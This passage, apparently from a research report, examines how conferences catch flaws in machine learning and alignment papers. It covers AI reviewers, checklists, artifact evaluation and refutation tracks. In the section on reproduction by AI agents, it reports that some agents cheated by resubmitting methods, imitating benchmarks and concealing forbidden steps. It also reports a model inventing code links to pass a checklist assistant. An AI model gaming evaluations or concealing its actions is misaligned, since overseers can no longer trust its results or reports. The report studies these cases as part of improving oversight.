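| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The 75% detection rate for evaluations is encouraging, since this stage checks whether the experiments are sufficient. But the category mixes different problems, and the test measured only how many planted errors the system found, not how many false alarms it raised. The system's significance stage also identified 53% of significance errors, but only 45% made it into the final review.

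A voluntary survey received 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and the people overseeing them. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. The AI reviews were labelled, so respondents' opinions of AI could have affected their ratings.

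In the pilot, about 47% of reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. That could mean the AI's objections were minor, or that reviewers ignored serious ones. The pilot can't show which, because every paper received an AI review, leaving no comparison group.

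### Randomized trials at ICLR and ICML

ICLR tried a more modest use of AI in 2025, giving reviewers automated feedback on their reviews. In a randomized trial covering over 20,000 reviews, Kim and colleagues found that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised reviews more informative. The trial doesn't show that reviewers found more flaws, but such feedback could help when a reviewer has noticed a weak comparison and written only that "the evaluation could be stronger".

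ICML 2026 tested two rules for reviewers' own use of language models. One banned them entirely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to find weaknesses or draft reviews. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the ban.

| | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
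| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Neither the decisions nor the scores differed by more than chance would explain. Area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive rule 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but about half the difference disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule reported a use it prohibited. Both figures are probably underestimates, since the survey was voluntary and excluded reviewers the conference had caught breaking the rules.

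Disobedience makes any effect of language models harder to see. In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned individual reviewers to a rule and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. The average difference in score was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 points in either direction. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive rule reported using a model, so the rules changed the behavior of about 69% of reviewers. If that also holds for the randomized reviewers, and the rules affect scores only through the use of models, the average effect of using one is at most about

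0.07/0.69 = 0.10 points.

Software that detects AI-written text found some in 65% of reviews under the permissive rule and 52% under the ban, a gap of only 13 percentage points. If the rules changed relevant use by no more than that, an effect of half a point would still be possible.

The trial found that allowing reviewers limited help from a model did not make them noticeably harsher or more lenient. It did not measure how well AI finds flaws, because neither of its two rules allowed reviewers to ask a model for a paper's weaknesses, and nobody planted errors or checked which criticisms were right.

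### Checking tools for authors

Authors can also use AI to find errors before they submit. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google offered to authors at ICML 2026 and at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. The system divides a paper into sections by theme and spends more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each section with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web for signs of invented references or theorems.

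The Google team tested the tool on 29 real errors in equations or proofs, from 26 papers whose authors had later corrected or retracted them. The tool found 90% of the errors, compared with 55% for a single request to the same underlying model. Using real errors is an advantage over planting them, but the corrections were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The team did not report how many false alarms the tool raised.

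Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 31% had run new experiments because of the feedback. The ICML version of the tool could point out missing comparisons, so some of these experiments may have added missing baselines, but the survey did not cover which experiments authors ran or whether the results reached the paper. About 35% said the tool had found significant errors in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Authors at the two conferences gave 857 responses for over 4,700 submissions, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond.

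Authors who find flaws before submission have weeks or months to run a proper baseline, instead of the one or two weeks of a rebuttal period, and can correct mistakes without embarrassment. They also have the training and test files. Google's tool reads only the manuscript, but a program with access to both files could find the 300 overlapping prompts in the sycophancy paper in minutes.

The weakness is that authors decide what to do with the results. They have good reason to fix a broken proof that a reviewer might discover, but less reason to add a baseline that beats their method, particularly if they expect human reviewers not to ask for it.

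### False alarms, unstable scores and shared blind spots

Critics of automated review worry that authors and area chairs will waste time on false criticisms. To measure how often criticisms are false, Zubeldia and colleagues gave the systems unaltered copies of the 15 machine learning papers and had other models judge each criticism. About 13% of the 69 criticisms from GPT-5.5 with long instructions were clearly false, compared with about 4% of the 99 from Skepthical. Across the leading systems, 67% of criticisms of the mathematics were clearly false, while general criticisms almost never were.

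Nine false criticisms in 15 papers is 0.6 per paper, which would be about 15,000 at a conference the size of ICML 2026. Human reviewers make false criticisms too. When Liu, Guo and colleagues used a language model to check reviewers' claims from NeurIPS 2021, it classified 18% of those concrete enough to check as refuted. Both studies used models as judges, which may make the same mistakes as the reviewers they assess.

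False alarms are a bigger problem when the flaw is rare. Suppose that a share *f* of papers have a certain flaw, that an AI reviewer reports it in a share *d* of those papers, and that it wrongly reports it in a share *a* of the others. The share of its reports that are correct is

*fd*/(*fd* + (1 − *f*)*a*).

If 5% of papers have train-test overlap, and an AI reviewer detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other papers (invented figures), only about 30% of its reports of overlap are correct. Varga's result for a single leaky paper therefore isn't enough to recommend the six models as leakage detectors. A report of possible overlap could still be useful if it led only to a question for the authors, who can easily check.

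AI reviewers' scores are less trustworthy than their lists of errors. Tu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score original ICML papers and copies in which GPT-5 had planted errors.

| Reviewing procedure | Original papers, out of 10 | Copies with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI review | 8.20 | 7.78 |
| Review with a separate search for errors | 6.81 | 6.31 |

More than ten errors per paper lowered the average score by about half a point or less, while changing the procedure lowered it by about 1.4. If a conference used such scores to decide which papers to accept, the scores would mostly reflect its choice of procedure. AAAI avoided this problem by not asking for scores.

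Blind spots are harder to correct, because AI reviewers share many of them. In Litvak's test, five systems from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two commercial tools) missed 29%, 40%, 58%, 43% and 70% of the errors. If they missed errors independently of each other, all five would miss

0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 = 2%.

These five systems and several others together missed 7% of the errors, while the best single system missed 29%. Combining models is therefore worthwhile, but adding more of them does little to catch the kinds of error they all overlook. This may be a particular problem for alignment papers. If a paper used a language model to judge whether answers were honest, an AI reviewer with similar training may make the same mistakes as the judge and so fail to catch them.

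Authors may also find ways to manipulate AI reviewers into judging papers more favorably than they deserve.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Developers often assess AI reviewers by how closely they match human reviews. This is convenient because ICLR publishes thousands of reviews. But human reviewers miss most planted errors, so an AI reviewer that matched them perfectly would too. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, found only 3 of the 180 errors in the November 2026 benchmark. Its training may not be the only reason, since a small model built to detect errors found only 5.

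Tu and colleagues compared GPT-5's reviews of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions with the human reviews. When its review included a search for errors, the model raised 59% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised, and 47% of its major points did not appear in the human reviews. When it ranked two papers, it agreed with the human ranking 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The figures don't justify counting the 41% as misses or the 47% as false alarms. A human criticism that the AI reviewer omits may be wrong, and a point that only the AI reviewer raises may be a valid one that the human reviewers overlooked. Even when two human committees reviewed the same NeurIPS papers, only about a third of reviewers' claims had a match in the other committee's reviews.

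Human preferences also don't show whether an AI reviewer catches the errors that matter, because a review can be specific, well argued and helpful and still miss them. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to log a paper's claims and check each against the evidence as it reads. In their example, it flags a paper that claims to work across domains but tests only one. Human evaluators preferred its reviews to those of all competing systems on three of four measures of quality. Yet it reported only 27% of the logical errors that experimenters had planted in another set of papers, compared with 21% for the best competitor.

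Planted errors give a firmer answer, but they may not resemble those in real alignment papers. Reruns of published methods can reveal real errors to test on instead. Researchers could give models the original KnowRL and FactGRPO papers, where the problems with the rewards are visible, along with papers whose results held up, and see which problems the models report. The models would need to have been trained before Amatya and colleagues published their rerun.

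## Checklists, code release and artifact evaluation

Neither human nor AI reviewers can find some flaws from the PDF alone. Conferences have therefore asked authors standard questions about their experiments and requested their code. Some conferences outside machine learning also have someone run authors' code. Researchers have often measured how many authors comply, but seldom whether the papers improve.

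### The 2019 reproducibility programme

NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a checklist and a public reproduction challenge together in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the conference expected code for accepted papers with new algorithms but did not require it, and that authors could wait until the final-version deadline to supply it. About 40% of submissions and 74.4% of final papers came with code, compared with fewer than half of final papers a year earlier. At ICML 2019, which also encouraged authors to share code, the share rose from 36% of submissions to 67% of final papers.

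A polite request was therefore enough to get code for most accepted papers. But some of it arrived after the reviewers had finished.

In 5,298 reviews, the reviewer reported that the authors had provided code. The reviewer looked at it in 2,255 of these cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). If each of a paper's four reviewers had an independent 43% chance of looking, at least one would look 89% of the time. However, the survey question was only whether they had looked at the code, which could mean opening a single file without running an experiment. Papers with code also received higher scores, perhaps because authors who share code tend to do more careful work.

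On the checklist, authors of 87% of submissions said they had clearly defined their measures, but 36% of submissions came with the answer that error bars did not apply. Since 89% of submissions described how the experiments had been run, at least a quarter included experiments even though their authors said error bars did not apply. About a third of reviewers (34%) found the checklist answers useful for evaluating the paper. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

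### What authors have to answer

In 2021, NeurIPS made a broader checklist part of the submitted paper and ran its second experiment with two committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* found about as much disagreement between the committees as in 2014. The checklist therefore brought no obvious jump in consistency, though the conference had grown more than fivefold, which could have hidden a modest benefit.

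The 2024 version has 15 questions, five of which relate to evaluation flaws. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints the full checklist.

| Topic | What authors must confirm or explain |
|---|---|
| Claims | The abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope |
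| Limitations | The paper discusses them, including tests on few datasets or with few runs |
| Experimental details | The paper gives the data splits and settings, and how the authors chose them |
| Statistical significance | The paper has suitable error bars or similar information |
| Data and code | Both are open, with instructions for reproducing the main results |

The guidance on claims is stricter than the question. Claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings", and the invented sycophancy paper's claim that its method "makes models honest" clearly fails that standard. But authors judge their own claims, and those who thought their abstract went too far would probably have changed it already. The sycophancy paper's authors could also answer "yes" to the question about data splits in good faith, without knowing that 300 test prompts were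 in the training data. None of the 15 questions covers missing baselines or whether anyone searched for overlap between the training and test data.

According to the template reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, but a "no" answer is generally not grounds for rejection. A copy of the NeurIPS guide, *paper information checklist*, lists the cost of extra computing as an acceptable reason for having no error bars. ICML (2024) accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. This leniency is meant to keep answers honest, since authors would have a strong reason to answer "yes" to everything if a "no" could get their paper rejected. But a paper with a completed checklist can still have any of the three flaws. FLAME, one of the five factuality methods that Amatya and colleagues reran, appeared at NeurIPS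 in 2024 without public code.

Language processing conferences have a similar list. ACL Rolling Review took most of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS version.

### A language model that checks the answers

Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, Goldberg and colleagues offered volunteer authors an assistant based on GPT-4. For each checklist question, the model received the paper, the authors' answer and their justification. It then wrote comments and marked the answer as fine or in need of improvement. Reviewers never saw the results.

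The assistant received 234 submissions of 184 different papers. It asked for improvements on 8 to 13 of the 15 questions in every one of them, and on 12 or more in over half. With so many warnings, authors could not easily tell a serious problem from a routine suggestion.

Even so, about 70% of the 63 authors who completed the surveys before and after using it found it useful, and a similar share planned to make changes. In the 35 survey responses that named specific changes, the most common plan was to improve the justifications in the checklist itself rather than the experiments. Fourteen authors planned this, while six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned the discussion of limitations, and at most two mentioned standard errors. When authors submitted the same paper twice, over half of the justifications they changed at least doubled in length.

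Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They gave another model three attempts to rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases the model invented a description of the hardware or a placeholder link to the code, and the assistant accepted it.

The most frequent complaint about the assistant was inaccuracy, raised by 20 of the 52 respondents who described problems. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which is now several generations old. But some of the weaknesses came from the assistant's design. It didn't read tables or figures, where a missing baseline would be most visible, and it didn't open links, so it couldn't check whether promised code existed.

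### A checklist learned from past reviews

Instead of writing the questions themselves, conference organisers could derive them from what reviewers have criticized before. Liu and colleagues, whose analysis of the 2021 NeurIPS reviews showed how rarely reviewers raise the same issue, built such a checklist in four steps:

1. A language model split the reviews into single claims. They kept only facts and requests that the paper itself could settle, which left 15,118 claims for NeurIPS.
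2. They removed details that applied to only one paper, such as the names of rare methods, and merged claims that were exactly the same.
3. Software arranged the claims in a tree, from broad topics down to narrow ones. A model then turned each group into a question, such as "Are baselines and SOTA comparisons adequate?" (SOTA means state of the art.)
4. They chose how far down the tree to go.

Finally, they calculated how often a reviewer's claim falls under the same question as something another reviewer of that paper wrote, and subtracted the rate for reviewers of different papers. Claims match too often by chance when the questions are very broad, and hardly ever match when they are very narrow. For NeurIPS, the difference was 4 percentage points with 2,000 questions and peaked at 10 points with 100. A list of 100 also gave the largest difference for ICLR.

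To test the lists, Liu and colleagues simulated reviewers with a language model. For 30 papers from each conference, they had 47 to 49 simulated reviewers each concentrate on one topic and give a score, and they treated the average as the target. If *v* is the variance between reviewers' scores and *b* is the amount by which a checklist shifts the average score, the expected squared error of a committee of *m* reviewers is

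*v*/*m* + *b*².

Adding reviewers shrinks the first term but not the second.

| | *v* | *b*² | Error with three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, no checklist | 0.82 | 0 | 0.27 |
| NeurIPS, learned checklist | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ICLR, no checklist | 0.84 | 0 | 0.28 |
| ICLR, learned checklist | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Before rounding, the reductions are 58% for NeurIPS and 21% for ICLR. The advantage disappears with about ten reviewers at NeurIPS and five at ICLR. The official NeurIPS checklist did almost as well in the simulation. With four reviewers, the error was 0.21 without a checklist, 0.14 with the official checklist and 0.10 with the learned one. Most of the gain therefore came from giving reviewers any shared list.

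"Error" here means distance from the average opinion of unaided reviewers, not from the truth about the paper. If almost all unaided reviewers missed a flaw, and a checklist made everyone notice it and lower their scores, the formula would count the change as bias and penalize the better checklist. The result is therefore evidence that a shared list makes scores more consistent, not that it helps reviewers catch more flaws.

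Liu and colleagues also ran a small study in which twenty people each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers. For one set, they had the checklist, already filled in by a language model. Judged by the papers' NeurIPS scores, participants put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 22% with it. The improvement is large, but the study used only six papers, and the model's answers about each paper may have helped as much as the checklist's questions, so an ordinary AI summary might have helped too.

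A smaller test by Liu and colleagues comes closer to measuring detection. They took 32 reviewer criticisms that had held up when checked against the final paper. A model with the 100-question list flagged the relevant question for 30 of them, but the test didn't count false alarms.

### How artifact evaluation works

An artifact is the code, data, model weights and configuration behind a paper's results. At many systems and security conferences, a separate committee, often made up largely of graduate students, evaluates artifacts after the reviewers have accepted the papers. The usual process is as follows:

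1. Authors who want to take part submit their artifact with instructions and a list of the results it should produce.
2. Evaluators install it and run a short test. If a file is missing or the installation fails, they can ask the authors for help.
3. They run the main experiments and compare the output with the paper, allowing for small differences.
4. The committee awards badges, which appear on the published paper.

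The names of the badges vary, but three levels are common. An "available" badge means that the artifact is in a permanent public archive, and "functional" means that it is complete, documented and runs. A "reproduced" badge means that the evaluators used it to obtain the paper's main results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which sponsors many computer science conferences, also has a badge for results that other researchers have obtained without using the authors' artifact.

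Artifact evaluation is usually voluntary and takes place after acceptance, so a paper whose artifact fails only misses out on a badge. Conferences wait until after acceptance mainly to limit the work. ICML accepted 26.6% of its submissions in 2026, so evaluating all of them would take almost four times as long as evaluating the accepted ones. Pineau and colleagues report that SIGMOD, a database conference, began testing in 2008 whether results were repeatable, and that its organisers recommended concentrating on accepted papers because these are likely to have more impact. Waiting also lets evaluators talk to authors more freely, since anonymity has ended.

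Contact with the original authors may matter more than anything else. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Raff tried to replicate 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so the gap may not be due to help alone. The same selection affects voluntary badges, since authors with messy code or doubtful results are less likely to apply.

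The 2019 NeurIPS challenge also relied on volunteers, and it also started after the deadline for final papers. Participants claimed 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Many participants were students whose professors had made the challenge a course project. Reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports. Pineau and colleagues declined to summarize them as a success rate because in most reports some results held and others did not.

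If two evaluators each spent ten hours (an invented figure) on a paper's artifacts, evaluating all 5,355 papers that ICLR accepted in 2026 would take 107,100 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person. A random sample of 200 papers would take 4,000 hours, which is far more realistic, and all authors would still have to prepare for a possible check.

Machine learning conferences ask for less. In its main track, NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code with their papers, ideally code that runs without additions. Authors whose code doesn't run must explain why, for instance because it needs special hardware. Reviewers don't have to run the code. NeurIPS instead considers a paper very well written if an expert could reproduce its results from the text. NeurIPS is stricter in its track for evaluations and datasets, where authors must submit any code and data in final form by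 the paper deadline, so reviewers can at least open them before the decision.

### When the code and the paper disagree

Checking released files can reveal problems that can't be seen in the PDF. Amatya and colleagues compared the papers on five factuality methods with the files the research teams had released.

| Method | Missing files or differences from the paper |
|---|---|
| FLAME | No code, trained models or reward models |
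| FactAlign | The available test prompts are a newer version, which shifts all scores by about 19 points |
| KnowRL | The learning rate is ten times the published one, the trained adapter is half the size, and the base model's name is a placeholder |
| FactGRPO | The settings give zero weight to a part of the reward that favors detailed answers |
| FAITH | Two training stages are shorter than in the paper, and the settings for another are missing |

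An evaluator who ran KnowRL's released training code would quickly have noticed that its learning rate makes the model decline nearly every question. The code also had a bug that removed a formatting tag before the software checked the model's reasoning for true statements, so it extracted 5.3 facts per answer instead of 11.8. Fixing the bug did not stop the refusals, so the bug probably didn't cause them, but it did make a central part of the reward work badly.

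Readers can't tell from FactGRPO's released settings whether the reward for detail contributed to the published results. The reward may have been active in the original experiment and switched off later, or the paper may describe a reward that its experiments never used.

Timing affects whether anyone can resolve such questions. The FAITH team was the only one to answer Amatya and colleagues before they finished their work. It supplied missing data and confirmed that it had lost a configuration file. If a conference asks for the files at acceptance, authors are much more likely to still have them and to remember which version they used.

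### Reproduction by AI agents

Much of this work is installing software, filling in missing settings and waiting for experiments to finish, and AI agents can now do a large part of it. Amatya and colleagues supervised Claude Code as it helped run their experiments and write analysis scripts. Test scores for reproduction agents from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A recent experiment on alignment methods gives a better indication. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). In 30 of the runs, the agent started with a human researcher's written idea and had to implement it faithfully, fill in whatever the description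 left out, and compare the result with the untrained model. Someone reproducing a paper has to do essentially the same thing. However, the main results concern how well the methods work, not how closely the code followed the descriptions.

Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, and five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. That comes to at most $960 for roughly 150 methods, or $6.40 per method. But each method trained a small model for about half an hour. Reproducing a published method at its original scale costs far more in hardware than in model use. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 547 hours that Amatya and colleagues spent on FLAME would cost about $1,640.

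Chen and colleagues also automated the comparison of code and text. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description, or if the description left out a detail needed to repeat the run. A similar monitor for published papers would have had a good chance of flagging KnowRL's learning rate and FactGRPO's zero weight, since comparing the settings with the paper is enough to find both. It would cost very little to run because it involves no training.

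Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed forbidden steps. An agent told to reproduce a published number could similarly keep adjusting settings until its result matched. Conferences can reduce this risk by having separate software score the trained model and by reading the record of what the agent tried.

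### Which flaws each check can reach

The three flaws call for different information, and the most familiar check, rerunning the authors' code, supplies little of it.

| Check | Missing baseline | Train-test overlap | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Not covered | Covers how authors split the data, not whether copies remain | Covered, but authors judge themselves |
| Learned checklist | Covered | Only if the text contains a hint | Partly, where the paper's text can settle it |
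| Rerunning the code | Confirms only the comparisons that authors made | Repeats the same inflated score | Only if the results change |
| Comparing code and paper | Can show that a baseline got less tuning | Can show how authors split the data | Can show that the paper describes a different method |
| Searching the training and test files | No help | Finds it, except in a base model's own data | No help |
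| Shared test set-up | Helps if someone enters the baseline | Hides test items from the authors | Helps if there are varied tests |

The sycophancy paper could earn every artifact badge, because its code would run, its data would be public, and evaluators would obtain the published 22% with the duplicates still in the data. The same problem occurred in a real paper, KnowRL, whose published gain in accuracy reproduced even though the model answered fewer questions correctly.

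A program can search for overlap between training and test prompts by looking first for identical prompts, ignoring spacing and capital letters, and then for prompts that share long runs of words. Paraphrases are harder to find, but a language model can convert every prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program can pick out the closest pairs for a person to read. Comparing 1,000 test prompts with 50,000 training prompts means 50 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Deciding what counts as a near copy takes more judgement, particularly if both sets come from the same templates.

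### Comparing methods in a shared test set-up

Researchers can avoid some weak comparisons by testing all methods in the same way. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, every method for a given problem started from the same model and had the same training budget. Agents submitted trained models, and a separate evaluator scored them on three to five benchmarks whose test items the agents couldn't see. The evaluator also tested the models' general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged any of these.

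For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

In the sycophancy example, the untrained model gives acceptable answers to 60% of the prompts that weren't in the training data, and the trained model to 71%. Training therefore closes 11/40, or 27.5%, of the gap to 100%. The one-line instruction reaches 75% and closes 37.5%. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which favors methods with consistent gains. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 42% but a geometric mean of 26%.

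Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method also beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten problems, but when agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. This suggests that an alignment paper with a single test offers weak support for a general claim, even if the test is clean.

A shared set-up doesn't guarantee the right baselines or equal effort. The evaluator accepted only trained models, so the organisers would have had to run a one-line instruction themselves to include it as a baseline. The best agent-designed methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems for which researchers had proposed ideas, but the researchers had a single attempt, while the agents could revise their methods for two days. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

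Repeated attempts also inflate the best score. If 150 equally good methods receive scores with a random error of 2 points, the top scorer will appear about 5 points better than it is. A test that nobody used to choose the winner removes this inflation. Chen and colleagues ran such a test with Petri, a tool that audits a model's behavior in simulated conversations.

The set-up also favored methods that work on small models after half an hour of training, so methods that need longer would look worse than they are.

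### Expensive training, retired judges and hazardous data

Evaluators don't always have to train a model to check an alignment paper, though the cost of training is the most common objection to rerunning one. If authors release the trained model, others can test it for a small fraction of that cost. Amatya and colleagues discovered KnowRL's refusals this way. Such tests can check a paper's results, but they can't confirm how the developers trained the model.

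In 2019, most papers with authors from industry had code by the final deadline, so proprietary code and data seem to be less of an obstacle than companies' frequent objections suggest. For confidential data, Pineau and colleagues suggest adding results on a public dataset. Authors who study a closed model can similarly repeat the main comparison on an open one, although a method may work on one model and fail on the other.

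LLM judges can become unavailable or change, which makes evaluations hard to repeat in a way that older fields of computing don't face. FLAME's judge, for example, is no longer available, so nobody can repeat that evaluation exactly. Developers may also update a judge without changing its name. Authors can reduce this problem by saving every answer and grade. The text of 1,000 answers takes up only a few megabytes, and other researchers can grade them again with a new judge or by hand. They could also check for the bias in the invented example, where the judge overlooked flattery in a smoother style.

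A paper on resistance to jailbreaks may involve hazardous material, such as prompts that extract dangerous instructions from a model, or a model that its authors deliberately made harmful. NeurIPS asks authors in its checklist about safeguards for releasing such material. Withholding it can be the responsible choice, but then the public can't check the results. Confidential access is a reasonable compromise. NeurIPS already requires reviewers to keep submitted code and data confidential and to use them only for reviewing, and a conference could hold a few artifact evaluators to the same rule. The evaluators could run the experiments on the authors' computers and publish only the scores and the number of test prompts they found in the training data.

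## Refutation tracks and other correction after publication

A flaw that gets past reviewers and artifact evaluators stays in the published paper unless someone finds it later and has a way to correct the record. Journals have editors who can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers across all fields in 2023, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026). The largest machine learning conferences generally have no comparable procedure. They lack permanent editors with the power to remove an accepted paper, and authors rarely withdraw one, even after admitting a mistake.

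In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit papers that dispute earlier ones, reviewers would check the submissions, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper.

### Papers that critics disputed after acceptance

Schaeffer and colleagues support the proposal with examples of prominent papers, some of them award winners, that later met serious objections.

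| Paper | Objection | Published | Objection raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to train private models on condensed data (ICML award) | No more private than a naive baseline, and worse than a standard one | 2022 | 2022 |
| A new optimizer | Its authors had tuned the standard optimizer poorly | 2024 | 2024 |
| An optimizer that sets its own learning rate (ICML award) | The core idea was eight years old | 2023 | 2023 |
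| Doc2Vec, a way to represent texts as numbers | A co-author called the results irreproducible | 2014 | By 2015 |
| OpenAI's paper on learning to summarize from human feedback | A formula presented as exact gives only an upper bound | 2020 | 2024 |
| More than 16 papers on deep reinforcement learning | Many claimed improvements were not improvements | 2015 or later | 2021 |

The first two objections concern baselines. The researcher who noticed the poorly tuned optimizer said the field wouldn't value a paper about it and never wrote one, so the correction exists only on social media.

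OpenAI's paper is about an alignment method. One technique in this area has a model write *n* answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The paper gave the difference between these selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula gives a difference of 0.64 for four answers. But if a model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true difference is zero. Later studies used the formula to examine what happens when a model is optimized too hard against a reward model. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check whether the correct values would change those studies' results.

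These examples show that flawed papers can pass review and win awards, but not how often this happens. Some also come from disputes in which members of Schaeffer's team were the critics. Lee cites a more systematic count from a narrow field. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Reviewers had therefore let through about 60 articles with weak baselines.

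### The case for a separate track

Schaeffer and colleagues think that reforming review is an impractical way to prevent flawed papers. Qualified reviewers are unpaid and in short supply, and conferences seldom punish careless ones. Finding and proving a deep flaw often takes much longer than a review cycle allows.

This argument is convincing for flaws that only retraining reveals, such as FLAME's loss of helpfulness. It is weaker for train-test overlap, which a program can check for before acceptance. A refutation track would also rely on the same overworked reviewers, though they would have far fewer papers to read.

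Under the proposed criteria, a submission should present rigorous evidence against a central claim of an influential paper, and do so constructively. The criticized authors could take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the word "reproducibility" in the track's name because a result can be perfectly reproducible and still not support the paper's conclusion, as happened with KnowRL.

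One objection to refutation tracks is that main tracks already accept critiques and have even given them awards. ICML's acceptance of AxBench is another example. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers often treat critiques harshly because they are indifferent to the older paper or connected to it. They give no acceptance rates, so their evidence for this disadvantage is anecdotal.

Critics also fear that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The criteria and the authors' right of reply should discourage those, but how well they work would depend on who enforces them.

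A refutation can also be wrong. Researchers who had reported that a defence against adversarial inputs was not robust later found errors in their experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest several rounds of exchange with the original authors, which would make reviewing slower than in an ordinary track.

### What conferences have adopted

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers, but no major conference appears to have opened such a track under that name by December 2026. The closest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which became an official NeurIPS track for the 2026 conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) traces the challenge back to a small experiment at ICLR in 2018. The organisers found that researchers had little reason to put effort into reproductions because the field rewards novelty. So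 from 2023 the organisers published the reports through TMLR, which gave participants a paper in a respected journal.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* is open equally to failed reproductions and confirmations. TMLR must first review and accept a study, and the track's committee then checks mainly that it fits the scope. Authors present the papers at the Sydney conference, which begins on December 6, but the papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

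The reproducibility track covers only papers published since 2025, so a study of FLAME alone would not qualify, because NeurIPS accepted FLAME in 2024. The track also has no stated procedure for attaching a failed reproduction to the original paper. The October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) reports 88 papers in a separate track for journal articles, 64 of them from TMLR, but gives no number for the reproducibility track.

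Researchers can also submit critiques to the main track. In April, NeurIPS (2026) introduced a "Negative Results" contribution type, which reviewers judge by its own standards. The reviewing guidelines require the result to be surprising, change how researchers approach an important question, and rest on deeper analysis than a failed experiment provides. One of the two example papers proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other overturns a common explanation of why neural networks generalize.

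A rerun showing that a one-line instruction works as well as the hypothetical sycophancy method would probably not qualify, since many readers would not be surprised. Its authors could still submit it under the "General" type, whose guidelines count new insights from evaluating existing methods as original.

Workshops are more open to corrections but have less influence. ML Retrospectives, held at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, invited researchers to correct their own earlier papers and point out conflicting claims in other papers. But workshop papers usually don't count as formal publications, so researchers have less incentive to write them.

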